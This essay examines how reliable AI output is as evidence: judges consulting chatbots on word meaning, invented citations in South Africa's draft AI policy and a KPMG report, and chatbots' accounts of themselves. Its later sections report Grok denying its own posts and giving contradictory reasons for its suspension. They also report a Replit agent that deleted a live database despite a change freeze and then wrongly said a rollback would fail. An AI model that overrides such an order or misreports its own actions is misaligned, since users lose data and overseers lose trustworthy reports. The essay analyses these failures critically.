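Newsom followed some of this advice three months later in *United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024). Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store at gunpoint in about a minute, without touching the cashier. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court had to apply that increase to Deleon because of earlier rulings, which all three judges thought were wrong.

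Judge Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately and concluded that the phrase requires some limit on the body, not just fear. Newsom agreed, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, and a phrase can mean more than its separate words. "White noise", for example, isn't literally white.

He asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the phrase's ordinary meaning. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and had fewer examples. This worried him, because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. On 9 August 2024 he asked the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

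The answers differed in length, wording and examples, but Newsom found that they shared a "common core". They all involved bodily contact or a physical object. He attributed the differences to companies setting chatbots to vary their wording, because most users want some variety.

Newsom also argued that the variation in the chatbots' answers makes them more like ordinary speech. If someone asked every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, people would word their answers in many ways, but the answers would overlap. He wrote that "that common core, to my way of thinking, is the ordinary meaning."

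The thirty answers, all printed in an appendix, mostly support his description. Handcuffs appear in 23 of them, and the rest mention actions such as holding, tying or locking someone up. Thirty runs would also probably reveal frequent exceptions. If one answer in ten lacked the common core, thirty independent runs would have only about a 4 percent chance of including no exceptions (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). But all the runs took place on one day, so they can't show whether later versions would agree.

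The differences that Newsom considered marginal could matter in another case. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and none of the other 26 answers do. Rosenbaum cites a 2006 case in which another appeals court approved the longer sentence for robbers who had pointed guns at people and blocked one victim's path. In a case like that, a judge who asked Claude only once might or might not get an answer that mentions blocking someone's path.

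The agreement among the chatbots is also less impressive than it looks, because the question was easy. Nobody disputes that handcuffs physically restrain people, but judges disagree about whether pointing a gun at someone does. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five other federal appeals courts require something more than a gun, while four others don't. None of the thirty answers mentions a gun. The most useful answer, from an extra run by a law clerk with the temperature set to zero, contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics", but a judge would still have to decide which category a pointed gun belongs in.

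### A dog in a hot car

In February 2025, three judges of the District of Columbia's highest court discussed ChatGPT in *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025). Niya Ross had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about 80 minutes with the windows down three to five inches. It was 98°F (37°C) outside, but nobody had measured the temperature in the car. The trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. On appeal, the judges had to decide whether common knowledge could fill the gap in the evidence, and two of the three decided that it could not.

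Judge Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions is harmful and got the answer "Yes". His three law clerks asked the same question and got slightly different answers, all beginning with a clear yes. Deahl then asked about the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had reversed the conviction of an owner who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25°F (−4°C). This time the answer was that it depends. Deahl thought both answers fitted common sense and supported convicting Ross but not the shepherd's owner.

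Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, tested ChatGPT on a different old case. In 2017, the court had held that a jury could not be sure that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 without evidence such as its mileage or maintenance history. The majority asked ChatGPT what a clean, working car of that kind would have been worth, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. ChatGPT had therefore confidently answered a question on which the court had found the evidence too weak for a conviction.

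Deahl replied by asking ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal cases. This time ChatGPT answered that it likely was, but that the value depended on factors such as condition and mileage. Adding the same standard to the question about the dog did not change the answer. Deahl took this as further support, but it also shows how much ChatGPT's answers can depend on the wording of the question. ChatGPT had given the majority a price well above $1,000 when asked for one, and it raised the doubts that the court had expressed in 2017 when Deahl asked about certainty.

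Deahl's question about the dog also left out two facts that mattered to the majority. The judges disagreed about how much shade the car had, and an animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" after firefighters freed her. The clerks' three answers showed that ChatGPT's "yes" was repeatable, but they didn't account for the missing facts.

Deahl wrote that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a good measure of common knowledge, since it could also tell him that the forty-first element is niobium. He argued instead that a claim is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. That argument uses the AI answer as testimony about heat and dogs, and a vet or a thermometer would have been a better source.

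### Why word meaning is an easier case

If a passer-by calls a fence "landscaping", that is a small piece of evidence about what the word means, because ordinary meaning depends on how people use words. The same person's opinion about the temperature in a parked car is only as good as their knowledge of cars. Newsom extends this distinction to chatbots. A model that has learned from millions of people's writing may reproduce their habits of speech. If it does, its output is evidence of how people use the word, even if nobody trusts the chatbot as a witness.

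The argument works only if the answers resemble answers from a sample of speakers. In *Deleon*, Gemini began all ten of its answers with the same 19-word sentence, which ten strangers would be very unlikely to do.

Newsom found another difference himself when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan" and it described only the sled. In parts of the United States, mostly in the South, the word means a knitted hat. A survey that included enough Southerners would probably have found that meaning. Newsom suggested adding context to the question, but a judge would first have to know that the regional meaning exists.

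Courts usually look for the meaning a word had when the contract or law was written. That was a small problem in *Snell*, where the policy dated from 2017, but a chatbot trained mostly on recent writing is less clearly a good guide to a text from 1787 or 1868. Newsom hoped that engineers would find a way to limit questions to a particular period.

The share of answers that agree also depends on the temperature setting. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

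| Temperature | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 60% |

The model is the same in every row, yet someone who counted its answers might report anything from a narrow majority to unanimity. Newsom could not find out which settings the public chatbots used. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, a law student's article in the *Southern California Law Review*, argues that the variation in answers is not real uncertainty because it depends on these settings. This goes a little too far, since at a temperature of 1 the shares of answers match the model's probabilities. But those are probabilities of the next word, and nobody has shown that they match the share of people who use a term in a certain way.

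### What happens with other models and wordings

According to Scher, the law professor Jonathan Choi compared chatbots with people more directly by putting the same ordinary-meaning questions to eight language models and 1,007 people. The agreement score was 0.051 for the models, which is close to none, and 0.285 for the people. This is a serious problem for the common-core argument, because people seem to share intuitions about these words that the models don't. But the people's score is also low, so some of the words may have no clear ordinary meaning.

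Choi also tested more than 2,000 slightly different versions of one legal question on GPT-4o. Some versions produced complete confidence in one answer and others in the opposite answer. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert found substantial variation even when they repeated the same questions to ChatGPT. Newsom's results may have been steadier because he asked for a definition of "physically restrained", which leaves less room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question about a hard case.

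Scher tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight disputes that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had already decided, rather than repeating Newsom's prompts. For each dispute, Scher had Claude write 100 versions of the question and told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with a number from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). Scher then averaged the model's five most likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave 100 a probability of 0.6, 50 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the score would be 60 + 15 + 0 = 75. Scher treated the text as clear if the score was near 0 or 100, and as ambiguous if it was in the middle.

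| Issue | Average score | Did the court find the text ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Is waiting for a security check "authorized attendance" at work? | 66 | Yes |
| Are airport screeners "law enforcement officers"? | 32 | No |
| Does "charged with" in a treaty include informal charges? | 43 | No |
| Is selling partners' crops a "farming activity"? | 98 | Yes |
| Can a Glock 17 loaded with 17 rounds take a "large capacity magazine"? | 100 | Yes |

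In the other three cases, GPT-4 Turbo was confident and the court found the text clear. Scher therefore reports that the model and the court disagreed in four of the eight cases, the last four in the table.

That figure is weak evidence against chatbots. A term can be ambiguous in general and still clearly cover a particular gun, so a confident "yes" to the Glock question doesn't contradict the court. The count can also overstate agreement. In an estate tax case, GPT-4 Turbo and the court both treated a phrase as clear but read it in opposite ways, which Scher's measure counts as agreement. The court is also the wrong standard for testing Newsom's claim, which was about how ordinary people speak. Judges use grammatical rules, other laws and government agencies' views, none of which a survey of the public would measure.

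The effect of wording is harder to dismiss, because in the first three cases in the table, the scores for individual versions of the question clustered around 0, 50 and 100. A judge could get a confident yes from one wording and a confident no from another. The average of 66 in the first case counts as agreement with the court, but it does not show this variation.

*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, describes Newsom's approach in *Snell* as brittle and poorly documented. They largely blame the chat window, which shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. They recommend free tools that collect many answers, display them side by side and save them. Such a tool would have made Newsom's thirty runs faster, and would make it easier for a judge to test twenty wordings than to choose one.

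They also worry that judges may turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, a concern that better tools would not remove. Newsom did so in *Snell* because the dictionaries had not settled the question. If dictionaries fail because people use a word in several ways, a chatbot can still produce one fluent definition, and a judge may mistake it for an answer to the dispute.

### Privacy and the right to respond

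None of these opinions makes AI answers binding evidence of what a word means. Newsom and Deahl wrote only for themselves, and the majority in *Ross* put its doubts about ChatGPT in a footnote that it did not need for its decision. Lawyers were still discussing *Snell* two years later. The legal magazine Colorado Lawyer (2026) described language models as "a useful tool, albeit subject to error and bias".

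Judge Howard, the third judge in *Ross*, agreed with the majority but wrote separately about the risks of using AI in court. He was concerned about bias and about the confidentiality of what judges enter into a chatbot. His court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before the argument. A judge who uploaded the briefs earlier could reveal who was on the panel to anyone with access to the AI company's data, and uploading a draft opinion could reveal the result. Howard saw no such danger in his colleagues' general questions. He approved of their use of ChatGPT because they had used it to help them think about the case and had made the decision themselves.

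That distinction can be hard to enforce. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided cases and then asked a language model to justify the decisions. An outsider who sees only the final opinion may be unable to tell whether the decision came before the model's justification.

The parties may also have no chance to respond to what a chatbot tells the judge. American judges generally may not discuss a pending case privately with outsiders, and Scher argues that consulting a chatbot could break this rule even when the judge means well. For example, a West Virginia judge phoned a medical centre to speed up a payment to an injured child, and the state's highest court held that good intentions did not excuse the call. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as an outsider. Scher points out that its answers are conversational and tailored to the user,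 but search results can be tailored too, and judges are allowed to search the web.

Either way, lawyers cannot challenge a chatbot's answer before the ruling if they have not seen it. Snell's lawyers had quoted dictionary definitions in their brief and could argue about them, but they apparently first saw ChatGPT's definition in Newsom's opinion. A judge could send both sides the prompts and answers before ruling, much as the parties in federal court must get a chance to respond when a judge takes written advice from a legal expert. Sharing the prompts would reveal little about which way the judge was leaning if the question was as general as the meaning of "landscaping".

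## Invented references in documents about AI: South Africa's draft policy and KPMG's report

Judges Newsom and Deahl told their readers that they had consulted a chatbot. But if a writer's reference list includes an article that a chatbot invented, the entry looks like any other, and only someone who tries to find the article will notice. In 2026, the South African government and KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, each withdrew a document about AI after outsiders checked the references.

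### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approved it. The 86-page draft proposed several new institutions, including an AI Safety Institute and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. It ended with 67 references.

Tyronne McCrindle, who runs Article One, a group that promotes public participation in government, had asked the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, for more time to comment. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle describes then learning that one journal in the reference list did not exist. McCrindle looked further, found six suspicious sources and wrote to the minister again.

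At about the same time, the news site News24 reviewed all 67 references. Its article *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that at least six were invented and gives five examples.

| Article cited (title shortened) | Journal named | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI" | AI Policy Journal | No evidence that the journal exists |
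| "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" | South African Journal of Philosophy | The managing editor said the journal never published it |
| "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa" | Journal of African Law | The article is not in the issue cited |
| "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies" | AI & Society | The editor-in-chief could not find it |
| "The Impact of AI on Social Justice" | Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy | The managing editor said the journal never published it |

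The reporters needed no special software for these checks, because a reference to a journal article gives the volume, issue and pages. They could look in the right issue or ask the journal's editor. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped them, searched for three of the articles and couldn't find them. He then asked an AI tool, which couldn't find them either. His own search is the better evidence, because AI tools also make mistakes about which articles exist.

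The six invented references are 9 percent of the 67, but the true share may be higher because News24 could not settle every doubtful entry. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10 percent or more of the academic references, a smaller group because some of the 67 entries were submissions to a government inquiry.

Officials could have caught the problem without checking the whole list. If six of 67 references are invented, a random check of ten has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 20 has an 89 percent chance. Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that Malatsi later admitted his department had not examined the bibliography.

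The department at first told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. On 26 April, Malatsi withdrew the draft. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews, quotes him calling the failure "not a mere technical issue". He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

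A month later, officials gave Parliament a more complicated account. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. But the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* reports that the committee's chair asked whether the Chilean document had contained the invented references. Jordan-Dyani replied only that this was part of the investigation.

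The Chilean document is unlikely to be the full explanation. Of the five invented articles in News24's story, four have "South Africa" in their full titles and the fifth has "Africa". A document from Chile would have had little reason to cite them. ChatGPT may have adapted a Chilean reference list to South Africa during translation or editing, but that is a guess.

Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft, while the department remained responsible for writing it. He did not formally withdraw the draft until 12 June, when he published a notice in the Government Gazette, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The department had hoped to publish a new version for comment in January 2027. By late October an official was saying March at the earliest, as Whitehead reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official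 Says* (2026). That would be at least eleven months after the first version. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told members of Parliament they had no mandate to brief them.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report summarised the firm's annual global study of customer experience. It also described how well-known organisations were using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

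GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the problems. It had set up an automated search for published reports with hallucinated citations, which are references that an AI system has made up or distorted. It had already reported on the consulting firms Deloitte and EY. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published on 12 June 2026, found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. The accounting news site Going Concern quotes the full breakdown.

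| KPMG's 45 citations | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 |
| Real source, but with a reworded title or invented details | 28 |
| Too vague or faulty to identify the source | 12 |

With some effort, readers could therefore trace most of the faulty references to something real. The larger problem was in the text of KPMG's report, where about half of the claims were invented or wrongly attributed to companies, according to an estimate in InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the investigation.

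KPMG's report described a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself for Emirates passengers. Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 that has no AI features and cannot change bookings. The Swiss bank UBS called KPMG's account of its AI agents factually incorrect. Switzerland's national railway denied that its passengers plan journeys with an AI tool for reducing their carbon footprint. Britain's National Health Service also rejected what KPMG had written about it, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

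KPMG took the report off its websites and began investigating how it came to be published, according to ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims*. The firm also stressed that people need to check AI-generated content.

### How an invented reference spreads

An invented reference often combines a real journal with a plausible title, so later writers have little reason to doubt it. Some copy it from a bibliography without looking for the source. Databases such as Google Scholar collect references from the papers they index, and can create an entry for a work that appears only in those references. The invented article then appears in search results with a citation count. An AI search engine that retrieves this entry, or a paper that cites the article, may present the article as real.

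Invented references can spread through copying, without AI. In *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described an article that the publisher Elsevier had made up to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 papers cited it, apparently because authors had copied the example or forgotten to delete it from a template.

The KPMG report shows how false material gets from a published document into AI answers. KPMG's description of Sara was online for about eight months, and journalists and researchers often cite the firm. By the time KPMG removed the description, false claims from the report had reached ChatGPT and Gemini, according to InternetUA.

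Anyone who then asked about airline chatbots could have received the story about Sara with a working link to a KPMG page that supported it. The reader would have had to ask Emirates or try the chatbot to discover the error.

Taking down KPMG's report did not correct articles that had already quoted it, or copies that AI companies had stored. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, called the consequences "extremely dangerous" because other researchers and the media treat reports from firms like KPMG as reliable. We don't know how many people saw the false claims in an AI answer, and the account of how the claims spread comes from GPTZero's own investigation.

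Exposing an invented reference can also help spread it. News24 printed its five examples in full, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, reprinted the story. A program that collects references from web pages could copy them without the explanation that they are false.

### How common invented references are

GPTZero also scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. It found over 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. That is about 1.3 percent of the papers, and all of them had passed peer review. If each paper had 50 references, about one reference in 2,000 was invented, which helps explain why reviewers who checked only a few would have missed them.

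The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6 percent of research papers from 2025, up from 0.3 percent in 2024. The Next Web adds that, at this rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million papers published in 2025 would contain invalid references. But 2.6 percent of seven million is 182,000, and 110,000 is about 1.6 percent. The two figures may come from different samples.

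Together with the NeurIPS count, they suggest that one to three in every hundred papers from 2025 contain an invented reference. This is the best current estimate, but it is rough because some suspicious references may be real though obscure, and a search may miss invented ones.

A misinformation expert's court declaration also contained invented references. *Kohls v. Ellison* challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) to influence elections. The state defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. Two of the articles he cited did not exist, and he named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had drafted parts of the declaration with GPT-4o, which had apparently filled in placeholders he left for citations. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let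 the state submit a corrected one.

### Did an AI invent the reference?

Hancock's admission is unusual. In most cases outsiders can show that a reference is false but can't show how it got there.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings because each investigation advertises its software. Its counts are therefore worth checking, and other people can check them. *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* reports that the Financial Times verified the findings about KPMG. The organisations named in KPMG's report could also confirm or deny what it said about them.

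GPTZero's explanation that AI caused the errors is harder to test. The AI Incident Database's entry on KPMG, *Incident 1563* (2026), describes the system used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. Other accounts leave out that uncertainty. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) presents AI as the established cause in a summary labelled as AI-generated. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 citation titles were fake, but does not make clear that 28 of the references had a real source behind them.

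People also garble references when they copy them from other papers, cite from memory, or translate a title so freely that nobody can find the original. But the increase in the *Nature* figures suggests that AI accounts for most recent cases. Even if people caused every invented reference in 2024 and continued at the same rate, they would account for only about 12 percent of the affected papers in 2025 (0.3/2.6 ≈ 0.12). AI is therefore a reasonable first guess for a newly discovered case, but the figures can't establish what happened in any particular document.

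*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in December 2026, shows how such a guess can become a recorded fact. A defence lawyer's brief in a murder appeal cited two cases that did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), she admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from. But she told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

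The court made no finding on where the citations came from. It struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so the court did not need to decide whether she was right.

Axis Intelligence, which runs a public tracker of AI incidents, nevertheless included the case among 48 documented incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved. Its published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. The entry even reported the lawyer's denial accurately. Newsroom America could not determine whether software or an editor had made the mistake.

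The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, because she may not have known that a research tool or a colleague had used it. A careful writer could cite *State v. Smith* as an example of invented citations, but not of citations invented by AI. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such a tracker would still include it.

### What a false reference proves

Suppose a policy paper states that automated hiring tools put rural applicants at a disadvantage and cites an article that does not exist. The invented reference leaves the claim unsupported but is not evidence against it, and there may be a real study that confirms it.

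The South African department therefore had a point when it said the references did not affect the policy's substance. Whether the country should have an AI insurance fund depends largely on cost and fairness, and neither question is settled by the absence of one article. But the department made this claim before it knew where the references came from, so it could not know whether other parts of the text had the same origin.

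Malatsi later argued that much of the content had not faced significant challenge, as Dludla reported for Reuters. This is weak evidence that the content was sound, because he had withdrawn the draft 16 days into a two-month comment period. McCrindle did object that the draft did not address whether South African regulators have jurisdiction over global technology companies, a gap that would have mattered even if all 67 references had been genuine.

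False references are also evidence about how carefully people prepared a document. Fourie expected them to make people doubt the credibility of the whole draft. Such doubts are reasonable, because drafters who did not look up their sources may not have checked their facts either. This is a reason to check the rest of the document, but not to assume that it is wrong.

The case against particular claims is stronger for KPMG's report, because the organisations it described contradicted them. The faulty references alone could not have shown that those claims were false. The report's descriptions of Emirates and UBS therefore cannot serve as evidence that AI agents work, though the false examples do not show that agents are useless to business or that the results of KPMG's customer survey are wrong.

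In *Kohls*, Hancock stood by his conclusions about deepfakes and offered real articles to support them. Provinzino found that she could no longer trust his declaration, without needing to decide whether those conclusions were right. She still denied the challengers' request to block the law while the case continued, for reasons that did not depend on his research.

The experts reviewing South Africa's policy can recommend changes or deletions and will replace flawed citations, according to Dludla. If they only find a real article to cite for each unsupported sentence, the new references will pass the kind of check that News24 made, but the sentences may still claim more than the articles do. It would be safer to read the research first and then decide whether each sentence should stay.

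## Grok's statements about itself

UBS could correct KPMG's report because the bank knows how it uses AI. People often assume that a chatbot knows itself in the same way, and ask it what it did and why. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is useful for testing that assumption because it answers questions publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can compare its posts about itself with other evidence.

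### A genuine screenshot

On 6 July 2025, an X user asked Grok whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok replied in the first person, as if it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that the reply spread widely and disappeared almost a day later. When users asked about screenshots of it, Grok answered that they were fabricated, explaining in one reply, "I don't respond in first person as Elon."

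Kat Tenbarge, who wrote the article, had a screen recording of the original post. Grok's reason for denying the post only described how it normally writes, which can't establish what it wrote on a particular day. A search of X presumably wouldn't have found the post once it was gone. Tenbarge warned that companies could use chatbots to rewrite history, but these replies don't show that anyone at xAI told Grok to deny the post.

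A month earlier, users had asked Grok about a screenshot of an insulting post in Musk's name. Grok answered that the evidence "leans toward the post being real but removed", since Musk often deletes controversial posts (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). Musk replied that he had never posted it. The Daily Beast treats the screenshot as fake, while Atlanta Black Star says it is hard to be sure. In both cases, Grok judged whether a missing post was real by how plausible it seemed.

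### One suspension, several explanations

On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. Gizmodo (2025) collected three of Grok's answers about the suspension. One attributed it to "inappropriate posts", and another to a statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. The third denied that it had happened: "I'm fully operational and unsuspended on X."

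The first two explanations could both be true if the statement about Gaza was the post that X objected to, but the third contradicts them. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok also blamed technical bugs and wrong answers that users had flagged, and BOOM (2025) found replies in which it blamed complaints from "pro-Israel users".

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in downplaying the episode, and X gave no official explanation, so one of Grok's reasons may have been right. But readers could not tell from the replies which, if any, was correct, and they could quote different replies as proof of censorship or of a harmless bug.

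### An apology on request

In late December 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that another user soon told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok produced a note expressing deep regret and stating that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". When someone asked for "a defiant non-apology" instead, Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels" and told critics to "Deal with it."

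Many news outlets reported only Grok's statement of regret. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collected examples, including Newsweek's headline "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls" and a CNBC report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." The Arizona Daily Star reported that xAI had not responded, and in the next sentence wrote, "Its chatbot posted an apology." International Business Times UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) called the statement a "formal apology".

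Readers could check part of the note because Grok had posted the image in public, but they couldn't check the statement that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. Other evidence gave little reason to believe that the problem was under control. Techdirt quotes a WIRED review that found that, several days after the note, Grok posted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The review is good evidence of what Grok was doing at the time, but it counted images of women, so it doesn't show whether Grok was still producing images of children.

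### How to recognise a company statement

xAI had apologised in its own name six months earlier, after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement, which includes the words "we deeply apologize". It traces the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that was live for 16 hours, and quotes three instructions to Grok that xAI blamed after running experiments. xAI also published Grok's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

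The company's apology appeared on the Grok account, where the chatbot's replies also appear, and this led people to attribute it to the chatbot. For example, KOST 103.5 ran the headline *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Readers trying to tell who wrote a post can learn more by opening the thread to see whether it is a reply to a user's request than by looking for the word "we". Grok used "we" after it came back online, when it answered a complaint with "Nah, we fixed a bug". The July statement opened as a general update on where Grok had been, whereas the January note was a reply to someone who had asked for an apology.

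Specific details also help if a reader can check them. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day. This matches a dated record of the incidents, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), in which Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error" at around 6 p.m. Eastern. A chatbot can invent times too, so the safest confirmation comes from outside the shared account. In May 2025, for example, xAI posted that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions. If no such post exists, a reporter can ask the company.

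A genuine company statement can still be self-serving. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the July explanation "a flimsy excuse" and linked the episode to Musk's efforts to put his politics into Grok. It noted that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them.

A company can also be legally responsible for text that nobody there wrote. In August 2025, Grok told a user that the German association Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this, and xAI gave the court no evidence for it. The regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order telling xAI to stop spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). It held that xAI runs Grok's account and had adopted the AI's statements by presenting them there. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI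 (Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises the case in English.

By that reasoning, xAI might be responsible for false claims in the January note, but that wouldn't make the note evidence that anyone at xAI was sorry or had started a review.

### Why a chatbot lacks the facts

People at X decided to suspend Grok's account. Unless someone put their reasons into the model's training data, its instructions or a page it could search, any explanation it gave could only be based on why accounts are usually suspended. A search might not have helped much, since many of the posts about the suspension were other users' guesses.

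Grok's answers about its instructions can sometimes be correct, because the model processes the system prompt along with each question. In February 2025, its answers to users described instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, then confirmed that an employee had added such instructions, as Czopek reports.

After the unauthorised change in May, the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have been responsible, and it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. This was a guess, because a system prompt doesn't normally record who wrote it. Even the wording of an instruction needs confirmation. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the May change, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust it, because chatbots make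 such things up.

A model's training data also end before its release, so they can't cover anything the company did afterwards. In May 2025, Claude's system prompt had to include the fact that Trump was president, because the model's training data stopped in October 2024, according to Platformer.

This gap makes a chatbot a poor source on the current state of AI. Google released an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro that same May that improved its coding. Claude could not have had information about the update without a web search, so a writer who asked which model was best at coding would have got an answer at least seven months out of date, though it might still have been in the present tense. Someone who cites such an answer to show that AI can't yet do something may be describing models that companies have already replaced. A web search can fill the gap, but then the writer can cite the pages it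 finds instead of the chatbot.

A model may fail to identify its own version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which researchers addressed four reasoning models by the wrong name. The models gave the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name.

The question also shapes the answer. During an argument between Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman in August 2025, a user asked Grok about the "danger" of letting a few people make broad decisions about AI's future. Grok began its reply with "Yes, I agree". Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk's Leadership of AI* presented this as an attack on Musk, although the criticism came from the user's question. Judge Schopf's reasoning had a similar problem, because he treated Copilot's answer about its own reliability as a sign of what its developers thought.

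### The database that could be restored

In July 2025, a wrong answer of this kind could have led a user to lose his data. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs on request. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an order to freeze all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway.

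Replit's quick-start guide was a better source. The guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to The Stack (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore. The agent ran on Claude models made by another company, Anthropic, so it may have had little information about Replit's features beyond what Replit supplied.

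The agent's explanations of its own behaviour spread even more widely. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and gave itself 95 out of 100 when asked to score the damage. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also asked it for an apology letter to Replit's support team. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so readers can't tell how far his questions led the agent to say it had panicked. The state of the database and a log of the agent's commands would show what it did, but not why it did it.

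Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer about the database. That might have produced a better answer or only a more apologetic one, whereas trying the rollback settled the question.

### What models can report

Some models can report a little of what happens inside them under test conditions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes testing this at Anthropic by changing a model's internal state and asking the model whether it detected the change.

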